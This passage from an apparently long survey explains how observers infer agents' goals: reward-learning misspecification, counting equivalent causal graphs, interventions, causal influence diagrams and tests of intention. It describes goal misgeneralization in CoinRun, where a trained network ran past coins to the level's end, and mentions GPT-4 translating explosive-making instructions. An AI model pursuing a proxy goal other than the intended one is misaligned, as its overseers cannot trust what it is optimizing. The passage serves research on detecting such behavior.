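| Network trained on an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network trained on this agent, with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network that starts near optimal and then adapts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
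| Network that adapts from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming one, but the neural network used to learn it introduced errors. The exact algorithm, which assumed that the agent was close to optimal, did better than the network trained with known rewards on all six agents without noise, including the biased ones, but worse on five of the six noisy agents. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks of the time.

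The random start is the clearest evidence for Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, this method predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, more than any other method, although the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. The exact algorithm inferred the best rewards but predicted only 25.7% of the actions. Several actions are often equally good in these mazes, which lowers all the accuracy figures, but an observer who chose the method that best predicted behavior would still have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

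Knowing the rewards in some tasks helps an observer only if the agent plans the same way in tasks where the observer doesn't know them. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It may be least likely to hold where the observer most needs it, because tasks with obvious goals, such as games, are often unlike the tasks where we want to learn what people value.

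### Small errors in the choice rule

Some errors are harmless when an observer has the right general rule but gets details wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward with the right optimal policies from any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal and the observer is wrong only about how noisy it is, the inferred reward also ranks all policies correctly, because a wrong noise level only rescales the reward. An observer who assumes strict optimality has no such margin for error.

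These results require the observer to know the discount factor, and people may not have a single one. Shah and colleagues note that people typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but that some later prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. If the dollar amounts are the rewards, the first choice requires a daily discount factor above 0.909 and the second requires one below it, so no single factor the observer assumes will fit both choices.

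In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. The theorem applies if potential shaping doesn't change the agent's behavior, the agent's actions affect what happens next in at least one state, and any function of transitions could be the reward. On their scale, the distance between two rewards is 0 if both rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the observer's discount factor differs from the agent's at all, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, or arbitrarily close to that. A constant reward, which ranks no policy above any other, is always at a distance of 0.5 from a reward that does, so the observer has no better guarantee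 than someone who guesses that the agent doesn't care about anything.

The same result holds for transition probabilities if S′-redistribution doesn't change the agent's behavior. Again, any error in these probabilities is enough. Strictly optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents all meet the conditions on behavior in both theorems.

Suppose a worker can give up 1,000 in wages this year to train for a job that will pay an extra 1,100 next year, and accepts such offers half the time. An observer knows the wages and wants to infer how much the worker would enjoy the job. If the worker's discount factor is 0.90, the job must be worth 1,000/0.90 = 1,111, so the enjoyment is worth 11. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.92 gets a total of 1,087 and concludes that the worker would dislike the job, by 13. Both answers fit the worker's choices perfectly. But if the worker could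 choose between this job and an equally well-paid one that they feel neutral about, the observer who assumed 0.92 would wrongly predict that they would take the neutral one. The arithmetic is the same if there is no discounting and 0.90 is the probability that the training leads to the job, so a small error in the transition probabilities can cause the same mistake.

Each error of 0.001 in the discount factor changes the estimated enjoyment by about 1.2, and doubling the wages would double that change. As in the stopover example from the previous section, the worst cases need very large rewards. A slightly wrong discount factor therefore does little harm when the delayed rewards are small compared with the preferences the observer wants to learn.

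Restricting the possible rewards can restore the guarantee. For example, Skalse and Abate show that their 2022 result on discount factors does not apply if the agent gets a reward for only one transition, because the discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal. But the observer needs to be sure that the true reward meets the restriction. Data can also replace this assumption. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors.

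Small errors in the estimated policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if an agent's policy changes continuously with its reward, two rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite orders can produce arbitrarily similar policies. For example, a soft-optimal robot with a bonus of 0.001 for staying in the hall stays there 50.04% of the time, and one with a penalty of 0.001 does so 49.96% of the time. Telling the two robots apart would take more than a million visits. Such a weak preference may not be worth learning, but a very erratic person's preferences would be just as hard to infer even if they were strong.

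### Options the agent never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent was choosing from. The main example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) is a shop that sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger one that looks dull. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will infer that people like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

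More data makes this worse. Suppose the robot is deciding between two hypotheses, that the flashy pack is worth 1 more to the shopper than the dull pack or that it is worth 1 less, and assumes the shopper chooses between them Boltzmann-rationally with a noise level of 1. Each purchase of the flashy pack then favors the first hypothesis by a factor of 2.7, and ten purchases favor it by about 22,000 to 1. If the robot knew that the shopper only ever saw one pack, it would learn nothing from the purchases. If it had no idea which packs the shopper saw, every reward would fit, just as every reward fits when the planner is unknown.

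Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who showed a robot the best available route through a grid containing lava. They varied the routes the person could choose from and the robot's list of those routes. The table shows how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the correct list. Each row averages 24 trials.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Error in the robot's list | Average loss |
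|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes routes the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes routes the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

When the person could choose the best route, the errors did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order. Swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so the losses and gains cancel. Leaving routes out still tends to make the robot overconfident about the reward, and adding routes tends to make it underconfident.

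The worst errors occurred when the person couldn't choose the best route and the robot's list lacked the bad routes that the person had rejected. In one case, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot's list contained this route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible, when the person wanted the opposite. A few such cases account for most of the average loss of 2.06. The median loss was zero, and the largest was 24.7.

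Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should err on the side of a long list, because it is then less likely to omit routes the person rejected. That seems right when people can find the best option. When they can't, a long list leads the robot to treat options they never considered as ones they rejected. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they missed one that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot's list included that route, and the robot lost 0.67 as a result.

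The problem grows with the number of options. A set of m options contains 2^m − 1 possible menus, so each new option roughly doubles the number of menus the person might have considered. Suppose the observer has a 2% chance of being wrong about whether the person considered any given option. The observer's whole list is then right 82% of the time with 10 options, 13% of the time with 100, and about one time in a billion with 1,024, which is the number of paths through ten two-way choices. Most of these errors may be harmless, but they can add up. If the shop had nine dull packs instead of one, and the shopper still noticed only the flashy pack, each purchase would mislead the robot by a factor of 5.9 instead of 2.7.

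The observer can avoid much of this by setting the menu of options. If the observer shows a person two routes and asks which is better, the person has exactly two options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* defines such a menu for each type of feedback, including an emergency stop, where the choice is to switch the robot off or let it continue. As with the pairs of dishes in the first section, the observer then needs many more answers. Even a menu of two can be wrong, because a person who didn't press the stop button may not have been watching.

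## Counting the causal graphs that fit the same data

To tell what an agent is trying to achieve, an observer needs to know what its actions cause. Records of a system's variables may not be enough to determine this, because different causal structures can produce exactly the same records. We can count the structures that fit a set of records because there are finitely many of them, unlike the rewards that fit a policy.

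A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. We assume that the arrows never form a loop and that the graph includes every common cause of its variables, until we discuss feedback and hidden variables below.

### Who told whom

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each either believe or disbelieve a rumor. Whoever starts it is equally likely to do either, and each listener ends up agreeing with the person who told them 90% of the time. The rumor could have spread in three ways:

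- Ann told Bob, who told Cat (Ann → Bob → Cat)
- Cat told Bob, who told Ann (Ann ← Bob ← Cat)
- Bob told both of them (Ann ← Bob → Cat)

Each combination of beliefs has the same probability under all three graphs. For example, the probability that all three people believe the rumor is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5%, in each graph. Even unlimited data on who believes the rumor would therefore not reveal who started it.

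This doesn't depend on the 90%. If a, b and c are the three beliefs, Bayes' rule gives

P(a) P(b|a) P(c|b) = P(c) P(b|c) P(a|b) = P(b) P(a|b) P(c|b),

so any data that fit one of the graphs also fit the other two. All three imply the same single independence. Ann and Cat agree 82% of the time, but once we know what Bob believes, Ann's belief tells us nothing more about Cat's.

Suppose instead that Ann and Cat each told Bob (Ann → Bob ← Cat), and that Bob believes the rumor exactly when at least one of them does. Bob is then a *collider*, a variable where two arrows meet. Ann's and Cat's beliefs are independent, but they become related once we know Bob's. For example, if Bob believes the rumor and Ann doesn't, Cat must. The other three graphs show the opposite pattern, so data can distinguish this graph from them.

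Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that graphs of any size imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders (as stated in Gillispie and Perlman, 2001, *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*). Only colliders whose two causes are not connected count. If Ann also talks to Cat, their beliefs are related anyway, so the collider at Bob can't be detected from the independences. Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*.

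Finding the right class requires another assumption, faithfulness. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines it as the condition that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails if Ann influences Cat both directly and through Bob and the two effects happen to cancel.

Even when faithfulness holds, a finite sample may not identify the class. *On inferential equivalence classes of causal models* (2026) considers the 12 graphs that connect three variables with two arrows and builds sets of graphs that contain the true one with a chosen probability. If the variables are normally distributed, as the paper assumes, the other graphs in the true graph's class are always as likely to be in the set as the true graph. Weaker effects or smaller samples add graphs from other classes.

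### How many graphs and how many classes

Three variables allow 25 causal graphs, which fall into 11 classes whose members fit the same data. The graph with no arrows is alone in its class. Six graphs have one arrow and form three classes of two, because either direction fits. Twelve graphs have two arrows. Three of these are colliders, in which both arrows point to the same variable, and each is alone in its class. The other nine form three classes of three. The last six graphs connect every pair of variables and form a single class.

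Gillispie and Perlman used a computer to count the classes for up to ten variables. The count for ten variables alone took about 2,250 hours of processor time.

| Variables | Graphs | Classes | Average class size | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 2.27 | 6 |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 2.94 | 24 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 3.33 | 120 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 1,067,825 | 3.54 | 720 |
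| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 3,628,800 |

Causal graphs that imply the same independences among their variables form a class. As variables are added, the number of graphs grows enormously, but the average class barely grows. With ten variables, perfect knowledge of the independences would narrow 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs to a single class, which contains fewer than four graphs on average. More than a quarter of the classes contain only one graph, which data alone would identify.

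The largest class belongs to the complete graph, in which every pair of variables is connected. It implies no independences, so any of the n! orderings of the variables fits. A tree without colliders has far fewer equivalents. If a rumor passes along a chain of ten people, any of them could have started it, and the starting point determines the direction of every arrow, so the class has ten members. In general, the class for a tree of n variables has n members.

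Complete graphs are also exceptional. Removing one connection from the complete graph on ten variables reduces the largest possible equivalence class from 3,628,800 graphs to 685,440, according to a formula in *Counting and Exploring Sizes of Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (He, Jia and Yu, 2015).

### Why the average stays small

He and colleagues found that in most classes, the graphs connect about half of all pairs of variables. This is the best case for an observer, because such graphs contain many colliders.

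In *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models*, Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues (2019) study how many arrows are left undetermined in random graphs. They put the variables in a random order and connect each pair with a fixed probability, with the arrow pointing from the earlier variable to the later one. Suppose that probability is one half, and a variable with 20 variables before it in the order has an arrow from one of them. Each of the other 19 has a one-in-four chance of also being a cause and not being connected to the one at the arrow's start. A single such cause creates a collider and fixes the arrow's direction, and the chance that there are none is 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4%. The undetermined arrows are therefore mostly among the first few variables, and adding more variables at the end hardly increases their number. They estimate that on average at most 3.5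 arrows are undetermined, however many variables there are.

The averages in the table give every class equal weight. An observer who thinks all graphs are equally likely should instead weight each class by its size, since a larger class is more likely to contain the true graph. With three variables, this raises the average from 2.27 to 3.16. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, prove that this weighted average also stays below a fixed bound however many variables there are, though they don't calculate the bound.

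They also prove that the ratio of classes to graphs approaches a positive constant, so the average in the table levels off. Its limit has only been estimated, at 3.75 from Gillispie and Perlman's figures and at 3.94 from simulations that Schmid and Sly cite. Sonntag, Peña and Gómez-Olmedo, in *Approximate Counting of Graphical Models Via MCMC Revisited*, sampled graphs with up to 31 variables and also concluded that the average class is small.

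### Sparse graphs

Most real systems probably don't connect half of all pairs of variables. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) shows that the reassuring average no longer holds if the graphs are sparse, there are hidden common causes, or the arrows can form loops. In the table below, n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant that differs from row to row.

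| Random graphs | Expected size of the true graph's class |
|---|---|
| All graphs without loops equally likely | Below a fixed number |
| Sparse graphs without loops, with a fixed average number of connections per variable | At least 2^(cn/(log n)²) |
| All graphs without loops but with hidden common causes equally likely | At least 2^(cn²) |
| All graphs equally likely, with loops allowed | At least 2^(cn) |

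The result for sparse graphs depends on arrows that can be reversed without changing the class. An arrow from X to Y is reversible exactly when Y's other causes are the same as X's causes. In a sparse graph, many variables have no causes, and many of their effects have no other cause, so the arrows between them are reversible. If m of these arrows share no variables, reversing any combination of them gives a graph in the same class, so the class has at least 2^m members. In a typical dense graph, only a few variables have no causes.

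The theorem covers graphs in which each possible arrow appears with probability p, where p is at least 6/n and shrinks faster than 1/log n. The exponent is of order (1/p)/(log(1/p))², so sparser graphs have larger classes. But the proof is about very large graphs, and with its constants it doesn't guarantee even one reversible arrow in a graph with a million variables. Simulations are better evidence for graphs of ordinary size. Simulations by He and colleagues sampled sparse classes with 100 to 1,000 variables and found that the typical size grew roughly exponentially with the number of variables.

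The number of equivalent graphs can grow exponentially while the number of facts the observer lacks grows only linearly. Twenty separate pairs of connected variables have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equivalent graphs, but the observer lacks only 20 facts, one direction per pair. The size of a class is a product over unknowns that may each be simple, and so is the share of reward functions that fit a policy.

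Loops create a similar ambiguity. Jahn and colleagues show how to reverse any loop and redirect the arrows leading into it without changing the independences. If a graph has several loops that share no variables, each can run in either direction, so the number of equivalent graphs at least doubles with each loop.

### Counting the members of a class

An algorithm can count the graphs in a class without listing them, even when there are millions. It starts from the essential graph, a summary of the class that shows an arrow where a connection has the same direction in every member and a plain line where the direction varies. Removing the arrows leaves separate groups of variables joined by lines. The directions in one group don't constrain those in another, so the algorithm counts the valid ways to direct each group's lines and multiplies the counts. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting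 and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2022) gives an example with two groups. One is a chain of three variables, which can be directed in 3 valid ways, and the other is a pair, which can be directed in 2, so the class has 3 × 2 = 6 members.

Within a group, the algorithm counts the ways to turn lines into arrows without creating a loop or a new collider. Each valid way has exactly one variable with no causes in the group. The algorithm of He and colleagues tries every variable as this starting point, works out which arrow directions follow, and repeats the process on the lines that remain. In one of their examples, the five possible starting points allow 2, 4, 3, 2 and 3 graphs, for a total of 14. The algorithm is fast for sparse graphs, but in the worst case the number of steps grows like n!.

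*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2020) gives the first method that is fast for every graph. It starts from a clique, a set of variables that are all connected to one another. The q variables in the clique can be in any of q! orders. Their order doesn't affect the rest of the graph, because every arrow between the clique and the other variables points outward. The algorithm therefore counts the possibilities for the rest once and multiplies by q!.

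Adding the results for all the largest possible cliques would count some graphs twice. Suppose four variables are all connected except for 1 and 4. The cliques are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, and each allows 3! = 6 orders, for a total of 12. But if 2 and 3 come first, the graph is the same whether 1 or 4 comes next. The two graphs that start this way, one for each order of 2 and 3, are therefore counted twice, and the correct total is 10. The algorithm corrects for all such double counting, and its running time grows at most in proportion to n⁴.

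Counting can become harder when an observer already knows some of the arrows' directions, perhaps because one event happened before another. Wienöbst and colleagues prove that counting the remaining graphs is then intractable in general, under standard assumptions about computation. Directions learned from experiments don't cause this problem, because an experiment reveals the direction of every arrow at the variable it changes.

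### Hidden variables

Hidden variables can leave an observer unsure whether two variables are directly connected at all. Suppose Ann told Bob the rumor and Bob told Cat, but Bob and Cat also read the same newspaper, which the observer doesn't know about. Ann's and Cat's beliefs are related whether or not Ann also told Cat, because the rumor could have passed through Bob. Knowing Bob's belief doesn't remove the relation, because Bob is a collider between Ann and the newspaper. If Bob believes the rumor and Ann doesn't, the newspaper probably supported it, so Cat probably believes it too. The independences are therefore the same with or without an arrow from Ann to Cat.

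Jahn and colleagues show that this pattern often occurs in random graphs with hidden common causes. The number of equivalent graphs grows so fast because the number of arrows that could be present or absent grows in proportion to n².

Data can also distinguish some causal graphs that imply the same independences. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) compares a single hidden cause of three variables with three hidden causes that each affect a different pair of them. Neither structure implies any independences, but only the single cause can produce every joint distribution of the three variables. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cat always agree about the rumor and believe it half the time, three independent newspapers, each read by a different pair of them, can't explain their agreement.

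Such patterns become more important as variables are added. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2025) covers graphs with hidden variables in which the observer knows the order of the visible variables, so later ones can't cause earlier ones. With three visible variables, unlimited data can distinguish 15 classes, and independences alone single out ten of them. With four visible variables, independences single out fewer than 10% of the classes. Jahn and colleagues' class sizes for hidden causes therefore describe an observer who checks only independences. The rest of the evidence is difficult to use because the other constraints are often inequalities that are hard to find.

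### What an intervention reveals

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The variable's usual causes no longer affect it, but it still affects other variables as before. Suppose we choose at random whether to convince Bob that the rumor is true or that it is false, before he hears it from anyone else, and then let it spread.

| Graph | Ann agrees with Bob | Cat agrees with Bob |
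|---|---|---|
| Ann → Bob → Cat | 50% | 90% |
| Ann ← Bob ← Cat | 90% | 50% |
| Ann ← Bob → Cat | 90% | 90% |

The three graphs now make different predictions, so repeating this one experiment identifies the right graph. Choosing Ann's belief instead would be less informative. If Bob's belief follows hers, the graph must be Ann → Bob → Cat. If it doesn't, the other two graphs remain. They form an *interventional equivalence class*, a set of graphs that cannot be distinguished using the original data and the experiment.

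According to Katz and colleagues, intervening on a variable reveals the direction of every arrow connected to it, and may also determine the direction of other arrows, if reversing them would create a loop or a new collider. In a complete graph with ten variables, for example, intervening on one variable shows which others come before it and which come after. If four come before and five after, only 4! × 5! = 2,880 of the 3,628,800 possible orders remain.

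It can take only a few experiments to identify a causal graph without hidden variables or loops. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, prove that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for any such graph with N variables, and necessary in the worst case, if each experiment can randomize any number of variables independently. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments. An experimenter who can randomize only one variable at a time may need 1,023.

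Typical dense graphs need far fewer interventions. In simulations by Katz and colleagues with up to 110 variables, one well-chosen intervention identified about half of the graphs in which half of all pairs of variables were connected, and two identified nearly all of them. When only a tenth of the pairs were connected, one or two interventions rarely identified the whole graph, because an intervention in one part of a sparse graph often reveals nothing about the other parts. For example, a graph made up of 20 separate connected pairs would take 20 interventions if each changed only one variable, though a single experiment that randomized one variable in every pair would identify the whole graph.

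Some hidden structure can't be detected by any experiment on the visible variables. If changing Ann's belief changes Cat's, we still can't tell whether Ann spoke to Cat directly or through someone we never observed. Carey and colleagues work out exactly which graphs remain indistinguishable in this way, including when the sample is selective. Among hospital patients, for example, obesity can appear to protect against death because serious illness makes other patients underweight.

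An observer may not need to identify a single graph if all the remaining candidates make the same predictions about the interventions that matter. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method that repeatedly chooses an intervention on which the candidates disagree, discards those that predict the wrong result, and stops when no intervention within a chosen cost limit can separate the rest. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate is then right about all interventions within that limit, which passive observation alone cannot guarantee.

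Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that classified images of three handwritten digits, in which ink color always matched digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, so these images couldn't show whether a network used shape or color. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answers 26% of the time, and from the color-based answers about as often. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to determine what a network was responding to. Its guarantee could fail without warning if a network worked in a way that none of the candidates described. In one such case, 20 additional random interventions exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees.

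## Goals and beliefs in causal graphs

We can represent an agent's goal in a causal graph. In a *causal influence diagram*, some nodes are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest are ordinary variables. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses, and an arrow from a variable to a utility means that the utility depends on the variable. The agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility.

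*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing users' opinions. A system whose utility also depended directly on those opinions, perhaps because its owner wanted to stir up anger, might choose the same posts. To infer the goal, an observer who knows the rest of the causal graph must find out which variables have arrows into the utility node.

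The arrows alone restrict how an optimal agent can behave. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. They prove that the best predictions may depend on race, through the school, but need not depend on gender. If changing only an applicant's gender changed the prediction, the program would be making errors, or the diagram or the assumed goal would be wrong.

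### Counting the candidate goals

If m variables might matter to the agent, there are 2^m − 1 non-empty sets of variables that could feed the utility node. For example, a cleaning robot's utility might depend on a clean floor, a low reading on its dirt sensor, a full dust bin, a pleased owner, or any combination of these, which makes 15 candidate sets. If every action that achieved one of the four has achieved them all, all 15 sets fit the robot's behavior, however long the observer has watched.

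An experimenter can separate the variables by offering choices between them. Suppose the robot cares about only one of the four. The experimenter lets it choose between an action that achieves the first two and an action that achieves the last two, then splits the pair it chooses in the same way. Each choice halves the candidates, so log₂ m tests, rounded up, are enough to find a single-variable goal among m variables.

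If any subset of the m variables might matter, the experimenter needs at least m tests with two possible outcomes whenever m is two or more, because t such tests can distinguish at most 2^t subsets. The experimenter can do it in exactly m tests by offering each variable separately, at a price low enough that the robot will pay it if the variable matters at all.

| Candidate variables | Candidate sets | Tests if only one variable matters | Minimum tests if any set may matter |
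|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 10 | 1,024 |

The number of sets grows exponentially, but the number of tests grows at most in proportion to m. This bound on tests assumes that each variable adds to the utility on its own. If the robot valued a clean floor only when its owner was pleased, testing one variable at a time could miss both variables.

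### The coin and the right-hand edge

A well-known failure of AI systems came from variables that always moved together in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

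The trained network could be pursuing at least three goals: the coin, the wall, and getting as far right as possible. All seven combinations of one or more of these goals fit its behavior in training. The ambiguity applied to the training process as well as to an observer, because a network pursuing any of the three would have earned the same rewards. Langosco and colleagues compare this to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, which new environments can remove.

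When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They then let the character pass through the end wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An agent whose only goal was to be at the wall would have stopped there or come back. These two tests, the minimum needed to distinguish three single-variable goals, leave "move right" as the best explanation. They don't quite rule out a goal that also includes touching the wall, since the character touches it while passing through.

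A test also has to make the agent give something up, or its results will be hard to interpret. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may not mean that the trained agent wanted the coin. It ran past coins that weren't in its way, and it may have got more of them because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

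The network also had a second output, called the critic, which estimated future rewards during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest beside the wall and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The part of the network that chose actions therefore moved the character on from the place the critic rated most highly. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic would have reached a different answer from one who watched the character.

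Some of their other tests involved different kinds of ambiguity. A network trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another network was trained to open chests, each of which needed one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In later mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect keys it could never use.

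Varying the training levels can prevent the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made the network much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. A network rewarded for reaching cheese in the upper right of a maze kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

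### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

In CoinRun, the researchers knew which part of the system made the decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers an observer who can experiment on a set of variables but doesn't know which are decisions or utilities. The paper defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. To test for this, it pairs each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable* that sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes.

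In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and can choose to go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 90% and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, it gets the cheese 30% of the time.

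If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will start going left. It will also start going left if the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The mouse's policy therefore responds to both the mechanism that determines its position and the mechanism that determines whether it gets the cheese.

To find out whether the mouse cares about its position or the cheese for its own sake, the experimenter breaks the link between them by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. The mouse now has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. The experimenter can also carry the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the cheese, it had been responding because of what its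 choice would achieve, so the choice is a decision and the cheese is its utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this method finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. The two most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way. The other three are that each agent's decisions and utilities are connected, that agents do not switch arbitrarily between equally good policies, and that only decisions respond to mechanisms in the way the mouse's choice does.

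The method also takes many experiments. It tests every ordered pair for an arrow, and the mouse example's three variables and three mechanisms make 30 pairs. To rule out an arrow, it has to try every combination of values of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods could replace this part.

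By their definition, a trained network whose policy no longer changes is usually not an agent, and they compare it to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on when the room got cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, the CoinRun network and its training process together adapt to where the coin is. The method would presumably mark the coin as the utility of this combined system, even though the finished network runs past it, so an observer who wants to know what a finished network will do needs a different test.

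*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also criticizes Kenton and colleagues for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. We could describe the mouse's world with the same causal structure but treat the ice and the placement of the cheese as ordinary variables. The method would then find no agent, even though nothing about the mouse has changed.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test of intention that applies to a finished policy, as long as the policy can respond to changes in its situation. The test is whether the agent would still act the same way if a particular outcome were guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get it.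 He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

Ward and colleagues define intention in two ways. *Subjective intention* depends on the agent's own utility and beliefs, while *behavioral intention* depends only on whether the agent changes its policy when someone guarantees the outcome. They prove that the two are equivalent if the agent acts optimally after every intervention and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better.

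The test gives a clear result in CoinRun. If the coin is right in front of the character, the network trained with the coin always at the end of the level still runs to the end, so it didn't intend to get the coin. A network trained with coins in varied positions takes the coin instead of running to the end, so it did intend to get the coin.

Intended outcomes include means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would skip any of these steps if that step's result were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that lie on a path of arrows from the decision to a utility. The test therefore identifies variables along the path, but an observer still needs something like the mouse experiment to learn which of them directly affect the utility.

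People and machines often act for several reasons at once. In another example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 5. If any one benefit were guaranteed, she would still donate, because the other two are worth 6. If any two were guaranteed, she would stop. An observer who guaranteed one outcome at a time would conclude that she intended none of them. The definition avoids this by using the smallest sets of outcomes that would change her behavior if guaranteed together. With m outcomes there are again 2^m − 1 sets, and Ward and colleagues say checking them all is infeasible in practice. An observer who could sell Alice each benefit separately would need only one test per benefit.

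It can also be hard to guarantee one outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence named the explosive in English, which made the text's subject more obvious.

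### What robust behavior reveals about beliefs

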